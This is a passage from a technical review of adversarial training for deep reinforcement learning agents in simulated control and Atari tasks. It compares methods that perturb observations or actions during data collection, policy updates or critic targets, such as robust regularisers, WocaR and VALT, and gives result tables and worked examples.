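| Reacher (a jointed arm) | −4.4 | −27.9 | −25.8 | −5.7 | −27.4 | −12.1 |

Attacking every step lowered the natural return on four tasks and did not clearly improve robustness on any. Attacking half the steps lowered the return under attack on three tasks, and the small gains on the other two are well within one standard deviation. The table omits the natural returns for half-attacked training because the published means and standard deviations are identical to those of the unattacked agents in all five tasks, which looks like a copying error.

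The DQN results were no better. With half the frames attacked during training, the natural score on Pong fell from 21.0 to 10.1, and the score under attack stayed at −21, the lowest possible. On the game RoadRunner, the natural score halved, from 45,534 to 22,944, and the agent scored 14 under attack.

The recipe failed in these experiments, but they don't show that the replay buffer caused the failure. Zhang and colleagues also applied the recipe to PPO, and the damage was worse. The hopper's natural return fell from 3,168 to 174 with half the steps attacked, and to 6 with all of them attacked. PPO has no replay buffer, so stale data can't explain this result. The training attack was also weak. PPO learns only the value of states, V(s), so the attack looked for an observation with a low V(s̃), which repeats the flaw in the earlier attack. A year later the same group successfully trained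 PPO on attacked episodes, using a learned adversary. Plausible causes of the failure in both algorithms are that the attacks began before the agent could do the task and that the value networks weren't yet trained well enough to guide them.

### Attacking only part of the time

Nakanishi and colleagues use attacks during data collection only to lead the agent into states it would otherwise miss, because their updates supply the perturbed observations. They mix attacked and unattacked behaviour in a ratio that depends on the task and the method. The method that trains a small network to produce attacks applies them all the time on the half-cheetah and half the time on the hopper, the walker and the ant. The method that uses PGD in its updates collects data under uniform random noise instead, all the time on the ant and half the time on the other three tasks.

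They report that training broke down when the ant was attacked constantly, because the agent became too pessimistic, and that a 50:50 mix generally worked well. They saw the same with their hybrid SAC-PPO agent. An adversary that was always present held back learning, especially on the ant, while training without one made the agent too optimistic.

Their ablation supports a weaker claim. Constant attacks slightly raised the median ant agent's worst score, and only one more run than usual settled on a poor policy.

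There is much stronger evidence for collecting at least some attacked data. Uniform random noise alone cut the return of an ant agent trained without collecting any from 6,062 to 3,808, and the MAD attack cut it to 402. An agent trained with the 50:50 mix scored returns of 6,552 under noise and 5,287 under MAD.

On the half-cheetah, the best ratio depends on the attack. Against an adversary trained with SAC, the agent trained on the 50:50 mix averaged 5,644 and the agent trained under constant attacks averaged 3,329. Against an adversary trained with PPO, the 50:50 agent averaged 2,660, less than both the constant-attack agent (4,796) and the agent with no attacked data in its buffer (3,332). Changing the ratio seems to change which attacks an agent is weak against as well as reduce its weaknesses, so a comparison based on one type of attack could favour either setting.

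The adversary that gradually grew stronger produced the most robust ant agent, with a worst score of 3,022 and a natural return of 6,420. This adversary also perturbed the observations used in the updates, so better data in the buffer may account for only part of the improvement.

### Separate buffers for rare attacks

If an adversary attacks only at a few critical moments, uniform sampling yields few attacked transitions. *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this in a simulated driving task, where the agent controls only the acceleration of a car that must turn left across traffic at an intersection. The adversary can attack at most five times in an episode of up to 30 steps. It uses PPO to learn when to attack and which acceleration to provoke. A gradient search then finds a perturbed observation that produces that acceleration.

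The driver learns with SAC and stores attacked transitions in one buffer and the rest in another. Each batch of 64 contains 32 transitions from each buffer. For a full-length episode with five attacks, uniform sampling would provide about 11 attacked transitions per batch. With the split, the learner draws each attacked transition five times as often as an unattacked one.

Each record contains both the false observation s̃ and the true state s. The critic receives s̃ as input, but its target uses the true next state, so it estimates the value of acting on one false observation and then driving with accurate ones. Ignoring later attacks causes a smaller error with five attacks per episode than with constant attacks. The learner uses s only to penalize differences between the policy's responses to s and s̃ in the attacked half of the batch.

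Because the critic doesn't receive the true state, oversampling attacked transitions biases its estimates. Suppose that in one of ten cases where the car observes a safe gap in traffic, the gap is false. Drawing the attacked transitions five times as often raises their share from 10 to about 36 per cent, so the critic undervalues driving into gaps that are real. A critic that received the true state would not have this bias, because real and false gaps would be different inputs. The separate buffer may also worsen staleness, because it fills more slowly and, at equal capacity, keeps attacked transitions for longer.

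The resulting driver was much safer than the alternatives in Wei and colleagues' tests, which used five training seeds and 500 episodes for each. Without attacks, it completed every turn. At an attack budget of 0.03, it completed 96.3 per cent, compared with 43.0 per cent for ordinary SAC and 68.0 per cent for the best alternative, a version of SAC with a safety constraint. At 0.07, it completed 61.3 per cent, compared with 38.7 per cent for the constrained version.

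It also drove more slowly, averaging 11.0 metres per second without attacks compared with 12.8 for SAC. An overcautious critic would have this effect, but the penalty on changed responses could too. Wei and colleagues did not test the two buffers without the penalty or vary the 50:50 split, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the buffers.

They also trained a variant with attacks at every step. It did worse than the original both without attacks and under rare, well-timed attacks, which they attribute to the lack of clean data. Under constant attack, the original collided less often than this variant but also completed slightly fewer turns. More of the original's episodes must therefore have ended without a completed turn or a collision, so part of its safety gain came from caution.

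### Adversarial fine-tuning after offline training

Attacks do less harm to exploration if the agent can already do its task. Ayabe and colleagues begin with offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy on a fixed dataset without interacting with the environment. They run TD3 for five million steps on recordings of an expert, with a penalty for actions that differ from the recorded ones. They then remove the penalty and run ordinary TD3 in the simulator for one million more steps while attacking the agent's actions.

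An evolutionary search finds the attacks, which are motor disturbances that cause the pretrained policy to fail. They can reach 30 per cent of the torque for the hopper and the half-cheetah and 50 per cent for the ant, and each stays constant for an episode. Ayabe and colleagues attack with probability q, which they set at 0.5 for the hopper and 0.1 for the other two. The next table gives their scores, averaged over five training runs, on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and an expert 100.

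| Training | Hopper: natural | Hopper: attacked | Half-cheetah: natural | Half-cheetah: attacked | Ant: natural | Ant: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline only | 111.1 | 13.7 | 96.6 | 12.1 | 119.9 | −21.0 |
| From scratch, under attack | 80.9 | 57.0 | 34.2 | 27.6 | 34.4 | 24.0 |
| Fine-tuned without attacks | 88.5 | 16.7 | 92.7 | 41.0 | 127.7 | 32.9 |
| Fine-tuned with random disturbances | 102.5 | 57.4 | 93.7 | 51.7 | 134.2 | 56.2 |
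| Fine-tuned under attack | 84.3 | 83.5 | 89.7 | 55.3 | 130.0 | 91.6 |

Fine-tuning under attack gave the best attacked score on all three tasks. On the half-cheetah, though, random disturbances gave nearly as high an attacked score and a higher natural score. The comparison with training from scratch is less informative, since the fine-tuned agents had also learned from expert data.

The attacks were stale by design, because the search targeted the policy before fine-tuning. The agents still withstood newly generated disturbances. A weak motor probably impairs most walking policies in similar ways, whereas a perturbed observation exploits the details of one network.

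Loading some of the clean offline dataset into the replay buffer sped up learning and improved the final score on the half-cheetah and the ant, though loading more than 10 per cent added little benefit. On the hopper, less offline data gave better results, which Ayabe and colleagues attribute to a larger mismatch between the clean data and the attacked environment.

They also tested two schedules for q over three million steps. The linear schedule raises q at a constant rate. The adaptive one follows the agent's performance:

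q ← q + η ( R̄ₙ − R̄ₙ₋₁ ), kept between 0 and 1

Here R̄ₙ is a running average of the agent's test scores and η sets the step size. Attacks become more frequent when scores improve and rarer when scores drop. A simple bound motivates this rule. If training at the current q improves the expected return by ΔJ, and changing q lowers it by at most L times the size of the change, then the return doesn't fall as long as q changes by no more than ΔJ/L. A linear schedule keeps raising q even when ΔJ is close to zero.

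Ayabe and colleagues chose the two schedules to give equal average exposure to attacks. The linear schedule concentrates its attacks late in training, and a replay buffer magnifies this. If q rises steadily from 0 to 0.6 over three million steps, it averages 0.3, but at the end of training, about half of the episodes in a buffer that holds the last million steps are attacked ones. Ayabe and colleagues suggest that this imbalance is why the linear schedule weakens ordinary walking.

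Their results partly support this. After three million steps the schedules were about equally robust, with attacked scores of 117.7 and 118.5 on the ant and 76.4 and 75.1 on the half-cheetah. The adaptive schedule had higher natural scores on all three tasks, most clearly on the hopper (97.5 against 76.5). But the adaptive hopper agent had scored only 75.0 a million steps earlier, so much of that gap could depend on when training stopped.

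### What attacked collection is worth

If the agent is attacked while collecting data, the replay buffer stores the actual reward and next state that followed its mistake. An attack applied during updates shows only which action the agent would take given a false observation, not the reward and next state that would follow.

Storing the perturbation is much less useful than storing the true state, because the learner can recompute the perturbation from the true state. The learner can also recompute attacks on actions if it stores the executed action and applies the current adversary's interference during the update. Storing the intended action saves that computation, but the data then reflects only the adversary that was present when it was collected.

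Lost exploration is harder to avoid, because an attacked step doesn't reveal the reward that the agent's own choice would have brought. The distribution of attacks can matter as much as their number. Suppose an agent needs 20 undisturbed steps in a row to discover a good gait. If the adversary attacks each step with probability one half, a given run of 20 steps has about a one-in-a-million chance of being free of attacks. If it instead attacks half of the episodes, the agent can practise undisturbed in the other half.

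## Attacking replayed states in the policy update

The simplest update-time attack changes only the actor's loss, leaving data collection and the critic unchanged. The learner takes true states from the replay buffer, searches around each one for the observation that most changes the current actor's output, and penalises that change. Zhang and colleagues introduced this robust policy regulariser in 2020 for PPO, DDPG and DQN. The penalty uses only the state s from each stored transition, so the buffer doesn't need to contain any attacks.

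### The loss for DDPG

DDPG's actor returns a single action π(s), and its ordinary loss is the mean of −Q(s, π(s)). The regulariser adds a second term:

L(π) = mean of [ −Q(s, π(s)) + κ · max over allowed s̃ of ‖π(s̃) − π(s)‖ ]

The double bars stand for the length of the change in action, and κ sets the weight of the penalty. One update has five steps:

1. The learner samples a batch of transitions from the buffer.
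2. It updates the critic as in ordinary DDPG, with a target computed from the true next state.
3. For each sampled s, it searches within the attack budget for the s̃ that moves the actor's output furthest from π(s).
4. It takes a gradient step on the actor's weights to reduce L(π).
5. It moves the slowly updated target copies towards the trained networks.

The weight needs tuning for each task. Zhang and colleagues tried values from 30 to 1,000 on the hopper, the walker and the ant, and from 0.1 to 3 on two smaller tasks.

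### Searching for the largest change

Step 3 can't use plain gradient ascent from the true state. At s̃ = s the change in action is zero, its smallest possible value, so the gradient of the squared change is also zero and the search never starts. Zhang and colleagues therefore use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which adds random noise to each step:

s̃ ← Π[ s̃ + η ∇‖π(s̃) − π(s)‖² + noise ]

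As in a PGD attack, Π projects the result back into the perturbation budget. The search ends at an actual observation, so it can underestimate the largest change but not overestimate it.

Convex relaxation has the opposite bias. It works through the network layer by layer to calculate bounds on the actor's output that hold for every perturbation within the budget. The learner then penalises the largest change these bounds allow.

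A very small actor shows the difference. Suppose that it has two hidden units:

π(s̃) = max(0, s̃ − 0.9) − max(0, s̃ − 1)

The true state is 1 and the budget is 0.2. The output is 0.1 at the true state and ranges from 0 to 0.1 over the whole budget, so it can change by at most 0.1. The crudest relaxation bounds each unit separately. The first unit lies between 0 and 0.3 and the second between 0 and 0.2, so their difference lies between −0.2 and 0.3, which allows a change of 0.3. This bound is too pessimistic because both units receive the same observation and cannot reach opposite extremes together. A tighter relaxation encloses each unit between two straight lines in s̃, so part of the shared input cancels when the second unit is subtracted from the first. This limits the output to between −0.1 and 0.2, which allows a change of 0.2. A gradient search without noise that starts at 1.1 finds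 no change because the output is flat there.

An efficient relaxation certifies a limit on how far an action can move at a given state, and Zhang and colleagues report that it takes only a constant factor longer than evaluating the network. On all five DDPG tasks, the certified limits were a few times smaller for penalised agents than for the others. These limits don't guarantee a return, because that would require tracing every possible change of action through the environment's dynamics.

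### The SAC version

SAC's policy is random, so the penalty has to compare distributions of actions. Nakanishi and colleagues built such a version, Robust-SAC, with the loss

L(π) = mean of [ α log π(â|s) − Q(s, â) + κ · max over allowed s̃ of KL( π(·|s) ‖ π(·|s̃) ) ]

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. If the policy draws one action coordinate from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ at s, and μ̃ and σ̃ at s̃, then

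KL = log(σ̃/σ) + ( σ² + (μ − μ̃)² ) / (2σ̃²) − ½

The learner sums this penalty over the coordinates. When the two standard deviations are equal, each coordinate contributes (μ − μ̃)²/(2σ²), so shifting the mean by half a standard deviation adds 0.125. Halving σ quadruples the penalty for the same shift in torque, so the penalty becomes stricter as the policy becomes less random.

Each update first computes the critic targets without an attack, as in ordinary SAC. The learner then takes five SGLD steps on each sampled state, updates the actor with the penalised loss, and adjusts the temperature and target copies as usual. Nakanishi and colleagues chose SGLD over convex relaxation because SGLD had worked better with PPO. They keep the search budget at zero for the first 100,000 environment steps, then raise it linearly so that it reaches its full value shortly before training ends.

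They tried weights from 1 to 300 and chose 10 for the walker, 30 for the ant, and 300 for the hopper and the half-cheetah. On the half-cheetah, they found no weight that preserved both ordinary performance and robustness. The chosen weight lowered the natural return from 10,985 to 6,350, and larger weights made training unstable.

### The bound behind the penalty

The penalty comes from Zhang and colleagues' theorem on what a policy can lose to its worst adversary. With V(s) for the policy's value without an attack and V*(s) for its value under that adversary, the full statement is

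max over s of [ V(s) − V*(s) ] ≤ C · max over s and allowed s̃ of TV( π(·|s), π(·|s̃) )

C = 2 [ 1 + γ/(1 − γ)² ] · (largest absolute reward in one step)

The proof treats the attacked policy as another policy in the unattacked environment. An earlier result in constrained policy optimisation bounds the difference between two policies' values when their action distributions are close.

The theorem assumes bounded rewards and an adversary that chooses each perturbation based only on the current state, using a fixed rule. Zhang and colleagues leave adversaries with memory or changing rules to future work.

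For DDPG the bound is uninformative as it stands, because any change in a deterministic action raises the TV to 1. Zhang and colleagues therefore add normal noise with standard deviation σ to each action. If a perturbation moves the action by a small distance d, the TV is then about 0.4 d/σ. (Their formula has twice this constant, but κ absorbs the difference.) At γ = 0.99, the bound is informative only for a TV below about 0.01, so the action may move by no more than about σ/40. A realistic controller would rarely meet that condition, so the theorem is better read as a reason to penalise changes in action than as a guarantee for any trained agent.

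The training loss also differs from the theorem because it averages over sampled states, whereas the bound depends on the worst state. Suppose that perturbations can produce a TV of 0.005 at 99.9 per cent of states and 0.8 at the rest. The average is below 0.006, but the maximum is 0.8, and an adversary only needs to steer the agent to the rare states to exploit them.

### Early results with DDPG and SAC

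The DDPG agents that withstood attacks better than those trained with naive adversarial training used this penalty. The next table compares the two ways of computing the penalty, again for the median of 11 training runs under the strongest of five attacks.

| Task | Plain DDPG: natural | SGLD: natural | SGLD: attacked | Convex relaxation: natural | Convex relaxation: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
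| Ant | 1,487 | 2,186 | 2,007 | 2,254 | 1,820 |
| Hopper | 3,302 | 3,068 | 1,609 | 3,128 | 1,202 |
| Walker | 1,870 | 3,318 | 1,210 | 4,540 | 1,986 |
| Inverted pendulum | 1,000 | 1,000 | 423 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reacher | −4.4 | −5.4 | −12.1 | −5.2 | −12.4 |

Both versions beat plain DDPG under attack on every task, but neither search was better on all of them. With convex relaxation, the walker's score under attack has a standard deviation as large as its mean. The higher natural returns on the ant and the walker are probably due in part to a weak DDPG baseline, since Nakanishi and colleagues' plain SAC agents reached 6,583 and 5,866 on these tasks.

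The 2020 group also tried the penalty with SAC in a smaller experiment, again reporting the median of 11 runs. With the penalty, the return under the strongest attack rose from 808 to 1,478 on the hopper, from 1,725 to 3,854 on the walker and from −212 to 1,940 on the ant. Natural returns fell slightly on the walker and by about a tenth on the ant. The penalty added a moderate amount of computation. With DDPG, training on the ant took 6.1 hours without a penalty, 7.7 with convex relaxation and 8.2 with SGLD.

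Shen and colleagues proposed a similar smoothness regulariser in 2020. According to Zhang and colleagues, it uses virtual adversarial training, which looks for the perturbation that most changes a network's output and so needs no labels. Shen and colleagues focused mainly on improving generalisation and less on attacks.

### Fresh attacks on old states

The learner recomputes the perturbation from the current actor every time it draws a state, so the perturbation can't become stale. The related penalty in Wei and colleagues' driving agent instead uses stored false observations that were aimed at an earlier policy.

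Robust-SAC doesn't solve the coverage problem, because it fills its buffer without attacks and so smooths the policy around states that unattacked policies visited. In states that an adversary leads the agent to, the actor may still respond erratically to small perturbations.

The ant results fit this account. The penalty raised the worst score across attacks from −1,953 to 68, which is still close to complete failure, although the natural return was 6,790. This doesn't show that coverage is the cause, since the penalty has other weaknesses. In Nakanishi and colleagues' own results, regularisation raised the worst score from −51 to 2,026 on the half-cheetah and from 337 to 5,180 on the walker, which contradicts their stronger claim that regularisation alone does not improve performance against strong attacks.

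Part of the coverage problem should be easy to fix. The penalty needs no action, reward or next state, so a learner could compute it on any plausible state, including states from episodes too disrupted to be useful for learning the task. This would make the policy smooth in those states, but the critic would still need recorded outcomes to learn which actions are right in them.

### Large changes and costly changes

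A large change in action doesn't always cause a large loss of value. In the earlier one-state example, the new policy a = 2s̃ − 1.1 chooses 0.9 without an attack, and the two extreme observations move its action to 0.5 or 1.3. Both changes are 0.4, so an action-distance attack could select either. But the first lowers the value by 0.24 and the second by only 0.08.

The penalty also corrects the wrong part of this policy, which has the form a = w·s̃ − c. The largest change in action is 0.2w, whatever the value of c, so the penalty reduces the slope w but leaves c unchanged, although c is too high. An attack that minimises the critic's estimate selects the observation 0.8, where a gradient step lowers c.

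Reducing the slope can do harm when different states need different actions. Suppose the true state is either 0.5 or 1.5, the best actions are 0 and 2 respectively, and the value again falls with the square of the error. The policy is a = 1 + w(s̃ − 1), and the budget is still 0.2.

| Slope w | Value without attack | Value under the worst attack | Loss caused by the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | −0.16 | 0.16 |
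| 1 | −0.25 | −0.49 | 0.24 |
| 0 | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0 |

A policy with a slope of zero ignores its observation, so the penalty is zero and the bound holds trivially. Yet of the three policies, it has the lowest value under attack, while the steepest has the highest value.

The distinction also appears to matter on larger tasks, based on scores from Nakanishi and colleagues. They tested SAC and Robust-SAC with MAD, an action-distance attack, and with a PGD attack on the agent's own critic.

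| Task | SAC: MAD attack | SAC: critic attack | Robust-SAC: MAD attack | Robust-SAC: critic attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 3,288 | 3,424 | 5,837 | 2,601 |
| Hopper | 3,194 | 3,281 | 3,237 | 2,947 |
| Walker | 4,288 | 3,550 | 5,784 | 5,180 |
| Ant | −27 | −23 | 4,847 | 1,687 |

MAD and the critic attack did similar damage to plain SAC on three tasks, and the gap on the walker is well within the noise. The critic attack did more damage than MAD to Robust-SAC on all four tasks. On the half-cheetah, Robust-SAC scored lower under the critic attack than plain SAC did. Some of Robust-SAC's success against MAD is likely due to training against nearly the same search that MAD performs. The remaining perturbations change the action less but in a more harmful direction, and a penalty on distance can't single them out.

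### When the critic is wrong

These results favour using the critic to choose the perturbation during training as well. For each replayed state, the learner would find the perturbed observation that leads the actor to the action the critic rates lowest. It would then either penalise the change in action that this observation causes or train the actor to choose a better action there. Zhang and colleagues point out that this attack fails if the critic has learned inaccurate values, if its estimates jump when the action changes slightly, or if its gradients give no useful direction.

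In the one-state example, a modest critic error is enough to make the attack choose the wrong observation. Suppose the critic estimates the best action as 0.8 when it is really 1. It then values the action 0.5 at −0.09 and the action 1.3 at −0.25, so the attack picks the observation 1.2, which is actually the less harmful of the two extremes. Any estimate of the best action below 0.9 reverses the choice. An action-distance attack that picked between the two extremes at random would choose the more harmful one half the time. The same error also makes the ordinary actor update move the unattacked action towards 0.8, so both updates raise c when they should lower it.

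Such errors are likely where the buffer has few samples. The attack's gradient is the critic's derivative with respect to the action, multiplied by the actor's derivative with respect to the observation. Critic training fits values at stored actions and doesn't directly fit the critic's derivative, but the attack follows that derivative towards actions the buffer may not contain.

For testing finished agents, Zhang and colleagues designed the robust Sarsa attack, which trains a new critic for the fixed policy. It collects fresh episodes and fits the usual Bellman equation, with an added penalty:

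λ · max over â near a of ( Q(s, â) − Q(s, a) )²

This keeps the critic's output from changing abruptly between similar actions, so its slope gives the attack a steadier direction. The method suits evaluation better than training, because each policy change would require a new critic trained on new episodes.

### Regularisers for offline datasets

An offline dataset is effectively a replay buffer that never receives new data. The agent can't visit the states an attack would lead to, so update-time attacks are the only kind available. *Towards Robust Policy* (Nguyen, Luu et al., 2024) compares several such attacks on the hopper, the half-cheetah and the walker. Its main agent is TD3+BC, which adds to TD3 a penalty for departing from the recorded actions.

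The undefended agent's average score over all tasks and datasets was 0.87 without an attack, on a scale where an expert scores 1. The average fell to 0.53 under an action-distance attack, 0.37 under an attack on the agent's own critic, and 0.32 under an attack on a critic retrained from 10,000 new transitions. This order supports the argument that a better critic makes a stronger attack, but the order doesn't hold on every task. The next table gives scores for agents trained on expert data, on a scale where an expert scores 100.

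| Task | No attack | Action-distance attack | Own critic | Retrained critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 102.7 | 32.5 | 43.8 | 26.2 |
| Hopper | 112.3 | 98.1 | 79.3 | 102.4 |
| Walker | 104.7 | 100.3 | 67.3 | 88.6 |

On the half-cheetah, attacks guided by the agent's own critic were less effective than attacks guided by distance alone. On the hopper, attacks guided by the retrained critic were the least effective of the three, perhaps because 10,000 transitions from an agent that rarely falls contain little information about what makes it fall.

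Nguyen and colleagues then trained agents with two defences. The actor defence penalises the squared change in action, much like the regulariser for DDPG. The critic defence leaves the actor's loss alone and adds a term to the critic's:

λ · mean of ( Q(s̃, a) − Q(s, a) )²

The idea behind the critic defence is that an actor trained on a smooth critic will also become smooth. Both defences use a five-step PGD attack to generate s̃ from states in the dataset. Averaged over the attacks, the score rose from 0.53 to 0.57 with the actor defence and to 0.55 with the critic defence. Nguyen and colleagues describe these as gains of 11 and 10 per cent, but the scores imply about 8 and 4. They also report results for the best of several penalty weights, which favours the defended agents. Training took 4.6 hours with the actor defence and 5.6 with the critic defence, compared with 3.1 without either.

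The benefit of the actor defence depended on the dataset. Under an attack on the agent's own critic, it raised the average from 63.4 to 72.2 on expert data and from 36.3 to 48.9 on a mixture of expert and mediocre data. On the third dataset, the replay buffer of a partly trained agent, the average fell from 21.0 to 18.9. That drop is within the noise, but the defence gave no gain against this attack on the dataset most like an ordinary replay buffer.

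The critic defence forces the critic to value nearby states alike, which removes information the actor needs when two nearby true states have very different values. For example, a walker that can still save itself from falling may be in almost the same state as one that no longer can. On the walker's expert data, with the attack aimed at the agent's own critic, this defence lowered the score from 67.3 to 48.3.

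## Putting the attack into the critic's target

A smoothness penalty works on one state at a time, so it can't teach an agent that a whole route is dangerous. A critic can learn this if its target assumes that the attack continues at the next state:

y = r + γ · (value of s′ under attack)

Suppose an agent stands at the fork before the two bridges, where the reward is 0 and γ = 0.99. From the start of the narrow bridge, its expected return is 10 without an attack, but a false position reading can make it step off the edge, for a return of 0. From the start of the wide bridge, its expected return is 8 without an attack and 7 under the worst false reading.

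| Choice at the fork | Ordinary critic target | Target with the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow bridge | 9.9 | 0 |
| Wide bridge | 7.9 | 6.9 |

Training the critic with the attack changes its preference from the narrow bridge to the wide one, using the same two stored transitions, one from the fork to each bridge. The learner computes the attack by running its own networks, so it needs no new environment steps, although the buffer still has to contain some falls. When the learner later updates the value of the state before the fork, it uses the fork's new value, so the attack's effect spreads backwards through the stored data one transition at a time.

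### The worst-attack critic

Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, trained a second critic on a target of this kind. They call the method worst-case-aware robust RL, or WocaR. Beside the ordinary critic Q it keeps a worst-attack critic W, with the target

y = r + γ · min of W(s′, a′) over all a′ in A(s′)

A(s′) is the set of actions that an adversary can induce at s′:

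A(s′) = { π(s̃) : |s̃ − s′| ≤ ε }

Here π(s̃) is a single action because the trained policy is deterministic. The adversary can therefore choose among actions instead of observations. On the ant, it searches over eight torques instead of 111 observation coordinates.

The learner recomputes A(s′) from the current policy at every update, so the attack can't go out of date. Liang and colleagues prove that, for a fixed policy, repeated updates towards this target converge to the policy's value under its strongest adversary over the whole episode, without the need to train that adversary.

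The set is hard to compute, so Liang and colleagues use convex relaxation to find bounds that contain it. They then take 50 steps of gradient descent to find the lowest value of W within those bounds.

The enclosure can only make the minimum too low. The two-unit actor from the discussion of convex relaxation produces actions from 0 to 0.1, but the crudest relaxation allows −0.2 to 0.3. If W(s′, a) = −(a − 0.1)², the true minimum is −0.01, but the relaxation gives −0.09. If this 0.08 gap recurred at every later state, the target would be about 8 too low. Limiting each torque separately adds to the error because it allows combinations of torques that no single observation produces.

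The actor's loss has three parts: the loss of the base algorithm, a term that favours actions with a high worst-attack value, and a smoothness penalty. At each state, Liang and colleagues multiply the penalty by an importance weight:

max over a of Q(s, a) − min over a of Q(s, a)

The weight is large where a wrong action greatly reduces the return and small where all actions lead to similar returns. In Pong, for example, it is large when the ball is close to the agent's paddle. The penalty also helps the worst-attack critic, because a smoother policy has a smaller set A(s′).

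### Success with DQN, collapse with SAC

Liang and colleagues combined WocaR with PPO for continuous control and with DQN for Atari games. DQN picks the action with the highest predicted value, so the inducible set is a short list of actions. Suppose the relaxation bounds the values of three actions at 9 to 11, 8 to 10 and 3 to 5. A perturbation might raise the second action's value above the first's, but it can't do the same for the third. The set therefore contains the first two actions, and the target uses whichever has the lower W.

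This worked well with a replay buffer. The strongest test was the PA-AD attack, in which a learned adversary chooses which direction to push the agent's action and a gradient search finds an observation that pushes it that way. When allowed to change each pixel by up to 3/255, PA-AD cut ordinary DQN's score on the game BankHeist from 1,308 to 102. Under the same attack, WocaR-DQN scored 754 and DQN with a smoothness penalty scored 489. On Pong the two defences were nearly equal, at 19.7 and 18.7. WocaR-DQN took about 18 hours to train, and the penalised DQN about 35.

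Nakanishi and colleagues could not get the same idea to work consistently with SAC. Their WocaR-SAC used convex relaxation to bound the actions an attack could induce, then searched within those bounds with five gradient steps. It learned two small pendulum tasks and began well on the half-cheetah, hopper, walker and ant. On those last four tasks, the return without an attack collapsed as they raised the attack budget towards its full value. Neither a tighter relaxation nor a second form of the actor's loss prevented this. The short search is unlikely to have caused the collapse, because it would make the critic less pessimistic, whereas the worst-case values were falling too low.

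They suspect that the actor never trained on perturbed observations. Its loss evaluated actions chosen from the true state, while the critic's target used actions chosen from the worst nearby observation. Suppose the true state is always 1, the perturbation budget is 0.2, the reward is −(a − 1)² and the policy is a = w·s̃ − c. An actor trained only at the true state learns to satisfy w − c = 1, which it can do with any slope w. At w = 2, the worst observation gives a reward of −0.16 per step, or a discounted return of −16 with γ = 0.99. At w = 10, the reward is −4 per step and the return is −400. Nothing in the actor's loss lowers the slope, so the worst-attack values can keep falling while the policy's response to the true state is perfect.

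A smoothness penalty would also lower the slope, but the losses that Nakanishi and colleagues give for WocaR-SAC don't include one. The original method relies on this penalty to keep the inducible set small. With discrete actions, a smooth network may leave only one inducible action at most states, which makes the worst-attack target the same as the ordinary target. When actions are continuous, an attack can nearly always induce a range of them. The collapse is therefore good evidence that a pessimistic target alone is unstable with SAC, but weaker evidence against the complete method.

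### An adversary with a soft limit

Virtual alternative training (VALT), which Nakanishi and colleagues proposed in 2025, puts the same adversary into both the critic's target and the actor's loss. The name refers to alternating training. The adversary still adapts to the agent, but it has no reinforcement learning process of its own.

VALT starts by softening the adversary's problem. Let V(s, s̃) be the value, in the true state s, of the policy's response to the observation s̃:

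V(s, s̃) = E[ Q(s, a) − α log π(a|s̃) ], with a drawn from π(·|s̃)

A hard-constrained adversary picks the allowed s̃ with the lowest V. The soft-constrained adversary picks a distribution ν over observations and pays a price for departing from a prior p, which is uniform within the attack budget. It minimises

E[ V(s, s̃) ] + β · D(ν ‖ p), with s̃ drawn from ν

D is a divergence, a measure of how far ν is from p, and the attack temperature β sets the price. (SAC's own temperature α is a separate quantity.)

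The first variant, VALT-SOFT, uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The best distribution for the adversary then has an exact formula:

ν(s̃|s) = p(s̃|s) · exp( −V(s, s̃)/β ) / Z

Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting this distribution into the adversary's objective gives the soft worst value:

V_soft(s) = −β log E[ exp( −V(s, s̃)/β ) ], with s̃ drawn from p

As β approaches zero, the soft worst value approaches the minimum. As β grows, it approaches the average under random noise.

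The second variant, VALT-EPS, starts from another family of divergences. At the extreme of that family, the solution has a sharp peak at the worst observation and is almost flat elsewhere. Nakanishi and colleagues approximate it with a mixture that puts a share ω on the worst observation and the rest on uniform noise:

V_eps(s) = ω · min of V(s, s̃) + (1 − ω) · mean of V(s, s̃)

They choose ω directly and don't derive it from β.

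For example, ignore entropy and suppose there are three equally likely perturbations, to which the policy's responses have values of 10, 8 and 2.

| Adversary | Chance of showing the perturbation worth 10, 8 and 2 | Value in the target |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 33%, 33%, 33% | 6.67 |
| VALT-SOFT, β = 10 | 22%, 27%, 50% | 6.06 |
| VALT-EPS, ω = 0.5 | 17%, 17%, 67% | 4.33 |
| VALT-SOFT, β = 2 | 2%, 5%, 94% | 4.07 |
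| Hard worst case | 0%, 0%, 100% | 2.00 |

At β = 2 the adversary chooses the worst perturbation 94 per cent of the time, yet the soft worst value is about twice the minimum. The policy's expected value against this adversary is only 2.42. The remaining 1.65 of the soft worst value is the penalty for the adversary's departure from the uniform distribution.

Nakanishi and colleagues set β at 8 for the half-cheetah, 2 for the hopper, and 4 for the walker and the ant. These temperatures are small compared with discounted returns of roughly 300 to 500, but the penalty on the adversary grows with the number of coordinates. Confining one coordinate to a tenth of its range adds a penalty of β · log 10, or about 9 at β = 4. Doing this for all 111 coordinates of the ant would add about 1,000, more than the whole return. The ant's adversary therefore has to concentrate on the coordinates where it can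 do the most damage, and the same β doesn't imply the same attack strength on different tasks.

### Why one critic can serve both sides

For a fixed agent policy, the symmetry theorem makes a separate critic unnecessary for the adversary, whose reward is the negative of the agent's. Let U(s, s̃) be the adversary's value for showing s̃ in state s. Then

U(s, s̃) = −E[ Q(s, a) ], with a drawn from π(·|s̃)

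and the adversary's best value at each state is −V_soft(s), the negative of the agent's soft worst value. The proof has four steps:

1. The agent's value under attack satisfies Q(s, a) = r + γ E[ V_soft(s′) ].
2. Multiply both sides by −1 and average over the actions that π chooses after seeing s̃. The first term on the right becomes the adversary's expected reward for showing s̃.
3. The second term becomes −V_soft(s′), averaged over the next states that follow when the agent sees s̃. These are the adversary's own transition probabilities.
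4. The negative of a minimum is the maximum of the negatives. −V_soft(s′) is therefore the most the adversary can get from s′, and the result is the adversary's Bellman equation.

The theorem assumes the adversary's value function is an average of this form over the agent's actions. The optimal adversary's value always has this form, so the assumption doesn't exclude the solution, though Nakanishi and colleagues acknowledge that it may look restrictive.

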